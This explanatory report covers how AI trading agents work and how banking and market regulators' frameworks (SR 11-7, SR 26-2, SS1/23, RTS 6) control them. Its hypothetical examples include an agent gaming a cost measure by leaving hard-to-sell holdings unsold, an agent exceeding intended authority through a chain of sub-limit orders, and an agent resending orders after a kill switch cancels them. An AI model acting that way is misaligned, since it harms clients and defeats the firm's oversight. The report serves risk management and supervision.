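# Risk frameworks for AI agents in trading

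## Trading agents and the four ways they fail

A trading agent is an AI agent that can prepare, send, change or cancel orders in a financial market. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that plans steps towards a goal and carries them out through software tools with limited human input. During 2026 several retail brokers opened their platforms to trading agents. Banks and fund managers have also been trying out AI agents, mostly away from the trading desk.

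Finance has long used automation, and firms control it in two ways. Model risk management is the practice of listing, testing, monitoring and governing the quantitative models a firm relies on. It was developed for models that turn data into estimates, such as the value of an option or the chance that a borrower defaults. Trading controls sit between the firm and the market, and can reject an order or shut down a system regardless of what produced the order. Agents don't fit neatly into either framework. An agent makes estimates, but its final output is a series of actions, and the US banking agencies left agents out when they revised their model risk guidance in April 2026.

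### Rules, forecasts and agents

Older trading software differs from an agent mainly in how much a person has to specify in advance. A fixed trading algorithm follows rules written by a programmer. A typical one splits a large sell order into small pieces and releases each piece when set conditions are met, spreading the sale through the day so that it does not push the price down. A forecasting model uses patterns in past data to predict a number, such as a stock's volatility tomorrow, but a trader or another program still has to decide whether to trade on it.

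An agent is given a goal, but its code doesn't specify the steps towards it, and two runs from the same starting point can take different routes. *GenAI*, a chapter of the December 2025 oversight report from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US brokers, defines agents as planning and acting "without predefined rules or logic programming". *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) places the three kinds of system in historical order, with the first automating rules, the second predictions and the latest whole workflows. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary and excludes fixed-strategy algorithms from its survey. Its definition of an agent is stricter than most, requiring among other things adaptive learning and some part in forming its own goals, but a trading agent can cause trouble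 without either.

Gong points out that the categories overlap in practice. An agent may call a forecasting model to estimate volatility, then hand its order to a fixed algorithm that splits it into smaller orders. The agent adds the choice of which component to use and when.

### From an instruction to an order

Suppose an asset manager uses an agent to rebalance a $400 million equity portfolio, which means buying and selling until each holding is back at its intended share of the total. The agent is told to finish by the close of trading and to do it cheaply. It can read news, query the portfolio's positions and send orders of up to $5 million each. After a good month, one stock makes up 6% of the portfolio instead of the intended 4%, so the agent has $8 million of that stock to sell.

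At the start of each pass through the agent's loop, ordinary software around the language model assembles a text containing the instruction, a description of the tools, and everything that has come back so far. From that text the model produces a plan, for instance to find the holdings that are off target, look for news about them, and sell the largest excess first. The plan alone has no effect outside the system. To act on it, the model has to write a tool call, a short structured request such as a query for current positions, which the surrounding software runs. The software adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Aldridge and colleagues describe a common version of this design, ReAct (for "reason and act"), in which the system works out its next step before it calls a tool.

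In the example, the first call returns the positions, which show the $8 million excess. The second returns no significant news. The third is an order to sell $5 million, the most the tool allows. When the order fills, the sale price comes back as a new observation. If the price held up, the obvious next step is to sell the remaining $3 million. If it dropped, it might be cheaper to wait an hour or sell something else first. Nobody at the firm has specified which to do. The loop ends when the model's output marks the job as finished or when the surrounding software stops it.

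There is more machinery between the tool call and the market. The order goes to an order management system, which records and routes orders, then through pre-trade controls, the automatic checks that can block it, and then to a broker or an exchange. Gong treats all this as the last of four layers, after data perception, reasoning and strategy generation, and separates what an agent proposes from what the firm ends up doing. In simplified notation:

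q = Λ(D; A, S)

D is the proposal ("sell $5 million") and q is the trade that reaches the market. A runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the agent can act without approval. S, on the same scale, measures how well the firm can observe and control the agent. Λ stands for the approval rules, limits and checks between the proposal and the trade. Gong does not estimate the function, so it is a way of organising the problem, not a result. It does make clear that two firms could run the same agent, get the same proposals, and send quite different orders to the market.

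### Who has to approve

Securities regulators describe the agent's freedom to act in coarser terms. Their international body, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), published a supervisory toolkit for AI on 25 May 2026, according to the Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026). A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq sets out the toolkit's four levels of human involvement, which would apply to the rebalancing agent as follows.

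| Level | What the system may do | In the rebalancing example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-in-control | It cannot act alone; a person uses its output or ignores it | The agent drafts a list of trades and a trader enters the ones she agrees with |
| Human-in-the-loop | It acts only if a person approves | The agent prepares the $5 million sale and sends it once the trader approves |
| Human-on-the-loop | It acts unless a person disapproves | The agent sends the sale while the trader watches and can stop it |
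| Human-out-of-the-loop | It acts without human involvement | The agent trades all afternoon and the trader sees the result after the close |

An in-the-loop agent sells only if the trader approves, whereas an on-the-loop agent sells unless she stops it, even if she is away from her desk. The levels describe what an agent is allowed to do, not whether anyone is watching it, so an on-the-loop agent with nobody at the screen is effectively out-of-the-loop. A single agent can work at several levels at once if the firm lets small orders through and holds large ones for approval.

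Under the toolkit, supervisors would consider human involvement as well as how complex the system is and how much harm an error could do to clients, the firm and the wider market.

### How far firms have gone by late 2026

Fund managers talk most openly about using AI for research. Hedgeweek's *Citadel, Bridgewater and Man Group expand AI use but warn against overreliance* reports that the three firms are extending AI across investment research and operations. Republic World's *Agentic AI Now Runs Research* gives examples of the research work. Man Group's AlphaGPT divides a project among three roles, which generate hypotheses, write the code to test them, and apply statistical and economic checks. Balyasny Asset Management says that about 95% of its investment teams use its in-house AI research platform, and that an agent now finishes in half an hour a macroeconomic scenario analysis that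 used to take two days. Both accounts come from the firms themselves and describe work done well before an order is placed.

There is less institutional evidence on agents that execute trades. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, a January 2026 post for FINRA, Ruppert listed trade execution agents among six types of agent that brokers were beginning to explore. He described agents generally as moving into "early practical deployment" but gave no numbers. Hua, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Quantitative Trading* that research systems concentrate on deciding what to trade, and that the evidence on order execution comes mostly from backtests, historical replay and dry runs. Gong expects "bounded autonomy" in the near term, with agents working as supervised assistants, monitors and tightly limited execution modules. However, a firm with a profitable execution agent would have good reason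 to keep quiet about it, so the public record may understate how widely these agents are used.

Retail brokers have gone further, at least in public. Moomoo began offering agentic trading in April 2026. Its US chief executive, Neil McDonald, estimates in Hindustan Times' *The AI shift turning everyday investors into mini quant funds* that agents could execute about 20% of the broker's volume by the end of the year. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that Robinhood introduced agents for its customers on 29 September, with a choice of OpenAI or Anthropic models.

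An October announcement from Interactive Brokers is the clearest example of the step from preparing orders to executing them. Under its existing service, a client's AI drafts trading instructions and the client reviews and submits them. The new service lets eligible clients authorise a connected AI to submit orders without the client approving each one, inside a separate partition that the client funds. One of the company's sample instructions is a small rebalancing job, trimming any position above 10% of the portfolio back to 8% every morning. The announcements describe what is on offer, not how many customers have handed over control, and McDonald's 20% is a forecast by someone with a product to sell.

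Across the financial industry as a whole, 52% of surveyed firms reported active adoption of agentic AI, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). The survey covered 352 fintechs and traditional financial institutions between October 2025 and January 2026. The 52% is made up of 29% running pilots and 23% that put themselves at the "scaling" or "transforming" stage. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services* (2026), the university's own summary, describes the 52% as "already experimenting", which seems the better phrase. Adoption was higher among fintechs (57%) than traditional institutions (45%).

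Agent use in trading is probably even lower than this figure implies, because the question covered agents for any purpose. Participation was also voluntary, respondents assessed their own progress, and more than a third of the firms had about 50 employees or fewer. Reuters (2026), reporting on a draft from the Financial Stability Board, a global standard setter, listed fraud detection, customer service and back-office functions as the current uses. Only about four in ten of the Cambridge respondents had AI of any kind at the pilot stage or beyond in trading and portfolio intelligence, compared with 79% in process automation.

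Respondents may also mean different things by "agent". Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, argue for scepticism about adoption claims because the industry has no clear definition and no way to gauge the return. Norman, in *AI in banks?*, quotes an unnamed industry boss at a Copenhagen banking conference who called the whole thing "a game of marketing". An anonymous remark is weak evidence, but the lack of a definition is a serious problem, since one bank may count as an agent what another would call a chatbot with a database connection. The lower Cambridge number has some outside support. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance cites a survey by the chipmaker NVIDIA, which is not a neutral party, in which 21% of financial institutions had put agents into production. Perhaps a fifth to a quarter of surveyed firms, then, have something agent-like in regular use, but neither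 survey shows how many of them let it send orders.

### Four failures

The rebalancing agent could fail in many ways. Some, such as a broken data feed or a software bug, are familiar from older systems, but four others are harder to catch with firms' existing controls.

Goal misalignment is a difference between what the agent pursues and what the firm wants. For example, an agent told to trade cheaply might keep its measured costs down by leaving hard-to-sell holdings unsold. An unintended action chain is a sequence of steps, each permitted or plausible alone, whose combined result nobody authorised, such as a run of $5 million orders that together move the price. Over-reliance means checking the agent's output or actions less than their reliability warrants, as when a trader who has approved two hundred good orders approves the next one unread. The last failure is a lack of decision provenance,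 the record that links an order to the inputs, instructions, model version, tool calls and approvals behind it. Without that record, nobody can later establish why the agent sold.

FINRA's December 2025 chapter names seven risks of AI agents, some of which overlap with these four failures. Ruppert repeated the seven in January. The closest match is on provenance. Under "Auditability and Transparency", FINRA warns that multi-step reasoning can make outcomes hard to trace or explain. Goal misalignment corresponds to "Rewards and Reinforcement", which concerns badly designed reward functions, the scores developers use to train a system. That category is narrower than goal misalignment, because a loosely worded instruction can also send a well-trained agent after the wrong thing. Action chains come under "Scope and Authority", the risk that an agent acts beyond the user's "actual or intended"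 authority. A chain can exceed the intended authority even when every order is within the agent's actual permissions, because the total can go far past what anyone had in mind.

FINRA's list has no separate entry for over-reliance. The closest is "Autonomy", which FINRA uses to mean agents acting without human validation and approval. But over-reliance can also occur when a person must approve an agent's actions and has stopped checking them, so adding an approval step addresses autonomy but may not reduce over-reliance. IOSCO warns in its toolkit, as quoted in the bulletin on Mondaq, that human overseers may be prone to automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. Firms seem to share this concern, as 55% of industry respondents in the Cambridge survey counted the loss of human oversight among the top risks of AI.

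The remaining risks on FINRA's list are data sensitivity, a lack of domain knowledge, and the general risks of generative AI, including bias and hallucination (false output presented as fact). Leaks of sensitive data are primarily a security problem. Poor domain knowledge and hallucination lead to wrong outputs, which can trigger any of the four failures. For example, an invented news item could start a chain of sales. Model validators have more practice finding wrong outputs than any other kind of fault.

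## How model risk management works and where an agent falls outside it

Value-at-risk (VaR) is one kind of model that banks know how to check. It estimates how much a portfolio could lose over a set period, at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose the asset manager in the rebalancing example belongs to a large US bank, and the bank's model puts the one-day 99% VaR of the $400 million portfolio at $8 million. If the model is right, the portfolio will lose more than $8 million on about one trading day in a hundred.

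From 2011 until April 2026, US banks handled such models under the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the guidance SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that introduced it. Its replacement, SR 26-2, has the same basic steps with less detail, so a VaR model would go through much the same process today.

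### How a bank checks a model

Under SR 11-7, a model is a quantitative method that uses theories and assumptions from fields such as statistics and finance to turn input data into "quantitative estimates". A model has three components. In the VaR model, the input component supplies the portfolio's positions and past price movements, the processing component turns these into a range of possible gains and losses, and the reporting component presents the $8 million figure to a risk manager. Validators have to check all three, since a correct calculation is little use if the data feed left out half the positions.

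The bank enters the model in an inventory of models that are in use, in development or recently retired, and then decides how much scrutiny the model needs. SR 11-7 called for banks to consider materiality but gave no method for assessing it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2, 2026) provides one, based on the model's purpose and its exposure, meaning how much the bank's decisions rest on the model's output. A VaR model that helps manage the bank's financial risk would rank high for purpose, and its exposure would rise as the portfolio grows. If a model ranks low on both, the bank may only need to identify it and watch for changes that would make it more material.

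Before anyone uses the model, validators normally examine its conceptual soundness, meaning the quality of its design and the evidence behind it. With VaR, the price history would be an obvious concern, because a model built on three calm years will probably understate the losses in a crisis. The validators would also run a sensitivity analysis, changing an input slightly to see whether the $8 million figure moves by a reasonable amount. A big jump can mean the model is unstable.

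The general principle of model risk management is "effective challenge", critical analysis by people with the incentive to look for faults, the competence to recognise them and the influence to get them fixed. Traders who use the model can contribute, but the Federal Reserve and OCC cautioned that users are less likely to question a result that works in their favour. A trader whose limit depends on VaR, for example, has little reason to complain that the figure is too low. Outsiders also need documentation. The standard in the covering letter to SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), is that people unfamiliar with a model should be able to understand how it operates, its assumptions and its limitations.

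Monitoring continues after approval. Staff check that the data feeds are still accurate and that nobody has changed the code without permission. They compare the model with a benchmark, such as a slower but more accurate model. They also track overrides, cases where someone ignores or alters the model's output, because frequent overrides suggest that the model needs rebuilding. SR 11-7 called for a review of every model at least once a year and a new validation after any material change.

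### What a back-test can show

The most distinctive part of validation is outcomes analysis, the comparison of a model's outputs with what then happened. VaR lends itself to this. Each day the bank compares its actual profit or loss with the model's figure, and counts an exception if the loss was larger. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, a correct 99% model should produce on average

250 × 0.01 = 2.5 exceptions

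The count in any one year also depends on luck. If exceptions are independent of each other, a correct model has an 11% chance of producing five or more in a year, but only about a 0.03% chance of producing ten or more. A bank that sees ten can be fairly sure that something is wrong, whereas five is harder to interpret. A low count is also weak evidence that a model is correct, because a model with a true exception rate of 2%, twice what it should be, has a 44% chance of producing four or fewer.

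The Federal Reserve and OCC acknowledged that back-testing doesn't always give a clear answer, and recommended other tests alongside the count of exceptions, such as checking whether they cluster. Five exceptions scattered through the year may be bad luck, but five in a single fortnight suggest that the model is too slow to respond when markets become volatile.

Even so, few business decisions can be tested this well. The model makes a precise prediction, the result is known the next day, and everyone agrees on what counts as an exception.

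### What changed in April 2026

SR 26-2 narrowed the definition of a model to "complex" quantitative methods. The definition now excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. VaR counts as a model under both the old and new definitions, but an algorithm that sells an equal slice of an order every ten minutes would probably not count under the new one.

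The agencies also became less prescriptive. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the two texts, notes that the new guidance sets no schedule for validation and has much less on the duties of boards. Supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor management of model risk leads to a breach of the law or to unsafe practices.

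In the guidance's third footnote, the agencies say that generative and agentic AI models are "novel and rapidly evolving" and therefore "not within the scope of this guidance". They add that a banking organization's "risk management and governance practices should guide the determination of appropriate governance ..." that the document does not cover. The principles still apply to "traditional statistical and quantitative models and non-generative, non-agentic AI models".

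So a bank that runs an agent still has to decide how to control it, but the guidance gives it no method. Sullivan & Cromwell also read the footnote to mean that agents remain subject to the expectations that apply to banks in general. The guidance can also cover only part of a system. If an agent calls a conventional volatility model before it trades, the guidance covers that model but not the part of the system that decides what to do with the forecast.

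The guidance is for banking organisations, so it does not cover most firms that trade, including hedge funds and proprietary trading firms. The agencies expect it to matter mainly to organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also find it relevant. The asset manager in the example is covered only because a large bank owns it.

In January 2024, Michael Barr, then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, had taken the opposite position, saying that banks using language models had to meet model risk management expectations, as ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators say banks responsible for ensuring AI complies with law* (2024) reported. Language models fit those expectations slightly awkwardly, because SR 11-7's definition of a model required quantitative output and much of what a language model produces is text. For qualitative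 methods outside that definition, a brief footnote in SR 11-7 called for "a rigorous control process". The 2026 footnote leaves more to the bank's judgement.

The American Bankers Association had called in October 2025 for a revision of the guidance, which it said predated recent technology, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA makes recommendations for AI policy, regulatory reform* (2025). After the change, Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, said regulators should still assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future", according to ABA Banking Journal's *Bowman* (2026).

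The OCC's bulletin on the revision, *Model Risk Management* (2026), said the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management and banks' use of AI, including agents. The request was still only a plan in June, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and there was no sign of it by early December. Two other documents are easy to confuse with it. On 4 November the OCC published a framework for its own examiners, which created no new requirements, as National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* explains. Later that month the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third agency behind SR 26-2, asked for comments on its IT examinations. That request mentions agentic AI as an emerging technology, but FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes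 questions about cybersecurity and technology risk, not model validation.

### The broader British definition

UK banks work under *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), a supervisory statement (SS1/23) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It sets out five principles, which cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model underperforms. The PRA also expects each firm to make a named senior manager accountable for the whole framework.

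The PRA's definition of a model is close to SR 11-7's, except that the output can be qualitative, so a language model's written opinion that a stock is overpriced could count. The PRA also asks firms to consider applying the relevant parts of the framework to complex rule-based methods that materially affect business decisions, even if they aren't models. A UK bank would therefore find it hard to argue that a trading agent falls outside its model risk team's responsibilities.

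| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Rule-based software | No explicit exclusion | Excluded if no theory underlies it | Firms consider including it if complex and material |
| How often to review | At least once a year | No fixed interval | Depends on the model's risk tier |
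| Main audience | Banks of all sizes, in proportion to their model use | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | UK firms with approval to use internal models for capital |
| Generative AI and agents | Not mentioned | Excluded | No general exclusion |

The British approach has support from the firms it regulates. The PRA discussed AI under SS1/23 with 21 firms in October 2025, according to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026) records that several participants at later industry meetings called the statement pragmatic, and that most saw no need yet for detailed rules on AI. Regulated firms seldom ask for more regulation, so their support is not strong evidence that the statement is sufficient. In an April 2026 letter to the Chancellor, Breeden and Woods,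 two of the Bank's deputy governors, noted that risk management practice needs to evolve as firms deploy more complex AI.

A broader definition brings an agent into the process, but validators then have to find something to test. SS1/23 still describes model outputs as estimates, forecasts, predictions or projections, and an order to sell $5 million of stock is none of these.

### Where an agent breaks the assumptions

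A VaR model produces a number, and someone then decides what to do about it, which gives the bank a chance to catch a mistake before it loses money. A trading agent's order commits the bank as soon as the agent sends it. The order may also change what the agent observes next, because a $5 million sale can push down the price. A VaR figure doesn't directly affect the next day's prices, although it could do so indirectly if many traders cut their positions in response. Testing an agent's individual answers would miss this feedback, so validators have to test whole sequences of steps in a market that reacts to the agent's orders.

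Validation also assumes that a model will keep behaving much as it did in testing. Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that this assumption is the main reason existing frameworks fail, because a system that keeps retraining on new data can drift away from the version that the validators approved. This is slightly unfair to SR 11-7, which called for continuous monitoring and for validation of material changes. The argument also applies less directly to the many agents that run on a language model whose parameters stay fixed between releases. But the behaviour of these agents still varies from run to run, and it can change when someone rewrites the instructions, adds a tool or switches to a new release. A firm can log the changes it makes itself and retest after each one, but it would be testing very often.

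A bank writes down what its VaR model is for before anyone uses it, and it should do more analysis before using the model for anything else. SR 26-2 retains this idea. An agent's use may be unclear even when its purpose is clear. For example, "Rebalance the portfolio by the close" states a purpose but leaves the order and timing of the sales to the agent. If the agent has a tool for trading futures, it might even hedge the excess holding instead of selling it. The firm can narrow the range of actions by removing tools and setting order limits, but an agent with real choices can still do something the validators never considered.

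Outcomes analysis needs an outcome to compare with the prediction. After the agent sells $5 million of stock, the firm knows the price it got, but not the price it would have got by waiting an hour. The usual remedy is a benchmark, such as the stock's average price over the day, which gives a useful measure of cost over many trades. But the average includes the agent's own trades, so if the agent drives the price down, the benchmark falls too and the sale looks better than it was. A cost benchmark also doesn't show whether the firm would have approved of how the agent traded.

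Banks are used to buying models they can't fully inspect. SR 11-7 had detailed expectations for these models, including evidence from the vendor about how it developed the model and a contingency plan in case the vendor stopped supporting it. SR 26-2 recognizes that a vendor may withhold its code, data or methodology, and emphasizes understanding the product and monitoring its results. Agents make this problem worse. A firm that rents a language model can send it as many test cases as it likes, but usually can't examine the training data, and the vendor may replace the model. Aldridge and Krawciw describe a hypothetical hedge fund whose trading signal depends on a vendor's model for turning news into numbers. An upgrade by the vendor could change the strategy's returns without setting off any alarm, because no single part of the system would be broken.

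### How much testing can prove

A bank could respond by testing the agent many times before it goes live. Suppose it runs 300 independent trials and the agent passes every one. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 passes in a row is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The highest failure rate consistent with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.01

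The bank can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. If the agent does 200 tasks a day, a rate of 1% would mean two failures a day, or about 500 in a year of 250 trading days. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but 300 clean trials aren't enough to show that. The bank would need about 150,000 clean trials to be equally confident that the agent fails no more than once a year on average.

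Running that many simulations is feasible, if expensive, but making them independent is harder. If the 300 trials consist of 30 market scenarios, each repeated ten times, and the agent always does the same thing in a given scenario, the bank effectively has only 30 trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to nearly 10%. The trials must also resemble live trading, including days when markets behave strangely. Someone also has to define failure. If the test only checks whether each order was within its limit, a run of permitted orders that together crash the price will count as a pass.

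The same arithmetic applies to VaR, where a bank could learn almost nothing from 250 days of data about a loss expected once in 10,000 days. Banks therefore back-test at 99%, where they expect a few exceptions each year to learn from. This approach doesn't suit serious mistakes by a trading agent, because a firm would have to let the agent make them regularly to measure how often they occur.

### A proposal in four layers

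Aldridge and Krawciw propose moving much of the work from periodic validation to four layers of controls that operate while the agent runs.

The policy layer covers what the firm intends. The firm reviews and approves the agent's reward function and records every version, as it would for any other risk policy. The engineering layer checks that the agent still behaves as approved, and includes a kill switch that responds to signs of low confidence inside the model. Aldridge and Krawciw don't want the switch to rely on the confidence a language model states in its answers, because they consider that stated confidence biased.

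The composition layer covers systems assembled from several parts, some from vendors. Its controls include having vendors confirm which version of a model the firm is using, and sampling the output of the whole system. The systemic layer is about other firms. If many of them train similar agents on the same news, they may all sell at once. In a simulation with two agents, crowding raised the risk of joint drawdowns, or large losses at the same time, from 39.2% to 79.3%.

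The most concrete part of the proposal is a monitor in the engineering layer that detects changes in how an agent makes decisions. It measures regret, the loss from acting on an expected cost when the actual cost turns out to be different. In the main example, an agent chooses how much to trade, z, according to the trading cost, c, and its other inputs, η:

z = η − θc, kept between −1.5 and 1.5

Here θ is how strongly the agent cuts back when costs rise. As long as the limits don't bind, average regret is

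½ θ Var(c) = −½ Cov(c, z)

where Var(c) is the variance of the cost and Cov(c, z) is the covariance of cost and trade size, a measure of how they move together. The right-hand side is the useful part, because the firm can calculate it from its own records of costs and trades without seeing inside the agent. For more complicated decision rules, the covariance with its sign reversed still gives an upper bound on regret.

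To test the monitor, Aldridge and Krawciw simulated 500 trading periods and raised θ from 0.2 to 1.2 at period 300, making the agent six times as sensitive to costs. The agent stayed within its position limit throughout, so a check on the limit alone would have missed the change. One version of the monitor reran the agent's decision rule with altered costs. Its measure of regret rose from an average of 0.107 to 0.502, above the alarm level of 0.251, and it raised the alarm seven periods after the change. A simpler version, which only tracked the agent's costs and trades, took 55 periods. Neither version gave a false alarm in the 100 periods set aside to check for them.

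This result is promising for a system that chooses trades by solving an optimisation problem, as the method assumes, but an agent that plans by generating text may not behave that way. Aldridge and Krawciw would treat a violation of the assumption as an alarm in itself, but this only helps if the agent satisfies the assumption when it is working properly. The monitor also detects only departures from approved behaviour, so if that behaviour was wrong from the start, the firm has to rely on the policy layer to catch it.

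The rest of the evidence is thinner. The headline figure, that 88% of finance professionals have no working governance framework for agentic AI, comes from an informal LinkedIn poll of people who chose to answer. A check of regulatory filings is more solid. Of 75 large US money managers that disclosed using AI, only 24 also disclosed a formal policy for governing it, though some of the others may have one they didn't mention. None of the paper's three real cases involves an agent that plans and places its own trades. The cases are a news-trading strategy built on a language model, a fund that had to sell assets after large losses, and an airline held liable for its chatbot's mistake.

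Aldridge and Krawciw also score existing frameworks against their four layers. They give SR 11-7 partial credit for policy and engineering, and no credit for the composition and systemic layers. The systemic score is fair, since a bank's validators can't see what other firms are running. The composition score seems too harsh, because SR 11-7 told banks to look at how their models interact and depend on each other.

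### The case for the existing guidance

The guidance already addresses several problems with agents, including the interaction of models. Both SR 11-7 and SR 26-2 warn that a sound model can be dangerous if people misuse it, which covers some of what can go wrong with an agent. Both also apply to vendor models. When a bank has to use a model before finishing its validation, SR 26-2 suggests limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in the meantime, which would be reasonable advice for almost any trading agent.

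Some people in banking think this is enough to build on. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) that examiners already have some tools to make sure AI systems operate safely. The Consumer Bankers Association's *The Mythos moment and what it means for banking* calls many core principles of model risk management "a good starting point". The association accepts that banks may not be able to test every scenario in advance, and suggests compensating with continuous monitoring, ongoing audit and automatic circuit breakers.

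The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* argues that regulators were right to remove a framework that didn't suit language models, but that putting nothing in its place is dangerous. It also contends that SR 11-7 governed individual models with named owners, whereas agents work in networks in which one agent's mistake becomes another's input. The piece overlooks SR 11-7's guidance on aggregate risk, but it has a point about networks. A bank can map the links between its conventional models because people decided in advance which model would feed which, but an agent may choose its tools or call on another agent in the middle of a task.

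The defenders of the existing guidance seem to be right about governance. Nothing in SR 26-2 prevents a bank from listing its agents in an inventory, giving each one an owner, and having independent staff challenge its design. They are less convincing on measurement, because continuous monitoring needs something to measure, and most of what an agent does has no equivalent of the VaR exception.

Bank examiners have asked about agents despite the exclusion. In June, CNA reported that examiners were drawing on existing frameworks, including model risk management, when they questioned banks about AI. By October they were asking what limits banks place on agents, whether anyone can audit an agent's decisions, and how the bank would shut one down, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). Those inquiries focused on areas such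 as cybersecurity, not trading, but trading firms have had to answer questions about limits and shutdown for their automated systems for years.

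## What order limits and kill switches already catch

Regulators in the US and Europe already require firms to check automated orders, including those from AI agents, before they reach the market. In the US the main requirement is the Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5), which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in November 2010. The EU has a more detailed regulation on algorithmic trading, usually called RTS 6, and the UK kept it after Brexit.

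### Who has to check the orders

The Market Access Rule covers brokers and dealers that can send orders directly to an exchange or similar venue, whether for themselves or for customers. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), from a case against the broker Knight Capital, describes the rule's requirements. A broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to block erroneous orders, meaning orders that have a price or size outside set limits or look like duplicates. The controls must also block any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a preset credit or capital threshold. The broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

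The asset manager in the rebalancing example isn't a broker, so this duty falls on whichever broker sends its orders to the market. The manager set the $5 million cap on each of the agent's orders voluntarily.

RTS 6 (*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017) applies to investment firms engaged in algorithmic trading. Trading is algorithmic if a computer decides details such as an order's timing, price or quantity with limited or no human intervention, which describes the rebalancing agent well. Having a trader approve each order may not change this. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) considers that trading can be algorithmic even if a person intervenes before the order goes out, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the law firm CMS's summary of ESMA's February 2026 guidance.

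RTS 6 exempts systems from its testing requirements if they only decide what to buy or sell and leave people to execute the orders by hand. An agent that drafts a list of trades for a trader to enter would probably be exempt. CMS points out that many asset managers have no direct connection to a trading venue, so in Europe too much of the checking may fall to the broker.

### One order, check by check

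If the asset manager does come under RTS 6, it has to test the agent in an environment separate from live trading before the agent can trade, and someone chosen by senior management has to authorise its deployment. The testing must ensure that the algorithm "does not behave in an unintended manner" and keeps working in stressed markets. This is a demanding standard for an agent, for the same reasons that agents are hard to validate. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of securities the agent can trade, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions, and the number of venues it can use.

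The agent then decides to sell 98,000 shares of the overweight stock at about $50 each, an order worth $4.9 million. A price collar blocks the order if its price is too far from the market, so it would stop an attempt to sell at $5 instead of $50. Other limits cap the value of the order, the number of shares, and the number of messages the firm can send to the exchange. The firm must also block the order if it would breach the firm's own risk limits. An execution throttle counts how many times the strategy has run and, after a set number of repeats, disables the system until a designated staff member turns it back on.

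This order passes every check and goes to the exchange. The trader in charge of the agent and an independent risk team must both monitor the trading in real time, with software that raises an alert within five seconds of a problem. After the trade, the firm compares its records with those of its brokers and trading venues, and recalculates its exposure.

RTS 6 requires a firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately if something goes wrong. Cancelling orders doesn't necessarily stop an agent, because it may respond to the cancellations by sending the orders again. The firm therefore has to shut down the agent as well, and RTS 6 requires that it can do so without disrupting the market.

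A kill switch can't reverse completed trades. If a trader stops the agent halfway through a rebalancing, it may have finished the sales without starting the purchases, leaving the portfolio with more cash than intended. RTS 6 calls for plans to manage outstanding orders and positions after a shutdown, and with an agent, someone will also have to work out which trades it had completed.

The firm has to review and validate these arrangements every year. This includes a stress test at twice the highest message count and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months.

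### Forty orders under the limit

Now suppose that a false news item leads the agent to sell holdings across the whole portfolio, in orders of $4.9 million each. Every order is below the $5 million cap. After forty of them the agent has sold

40 × $4.9 million = $196 million

which is 49% of the portfolio. A cumulative limit would stop this by adding the orders together. If the limit is $20 million a day, the first four orders pass, for a total of $19.6 million. The fifth would take the total to $24.5 million, so the control blocks it.

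Here is how some of the checks would work, with illustrative settings for everything except the cap.

| Check | One order of $4.9 million | Forty orders of $4.9 million |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum order value of $5 million | Passes | All pass |
| Price collar of 5% around the current market price | Passes if priced near the market | All pass if each is priced near the market at the time |
| Execution throttle of ten repeats | Passes | Stops the agent after $49 million |
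| Cumulative limit of $20 million a day | Passes | Stops the agent after $19.6 million |

A cumulative limit that counts only completed sales could let the agent send all forty orders before the first one fills. RTS 6 avoids this by requiring firms to include each order in their calculations as soon as they send it. A limit on the net total can also miss large trades, because an agent that sells $100 million of one stock and buys $100 million of another has a net total of zero.

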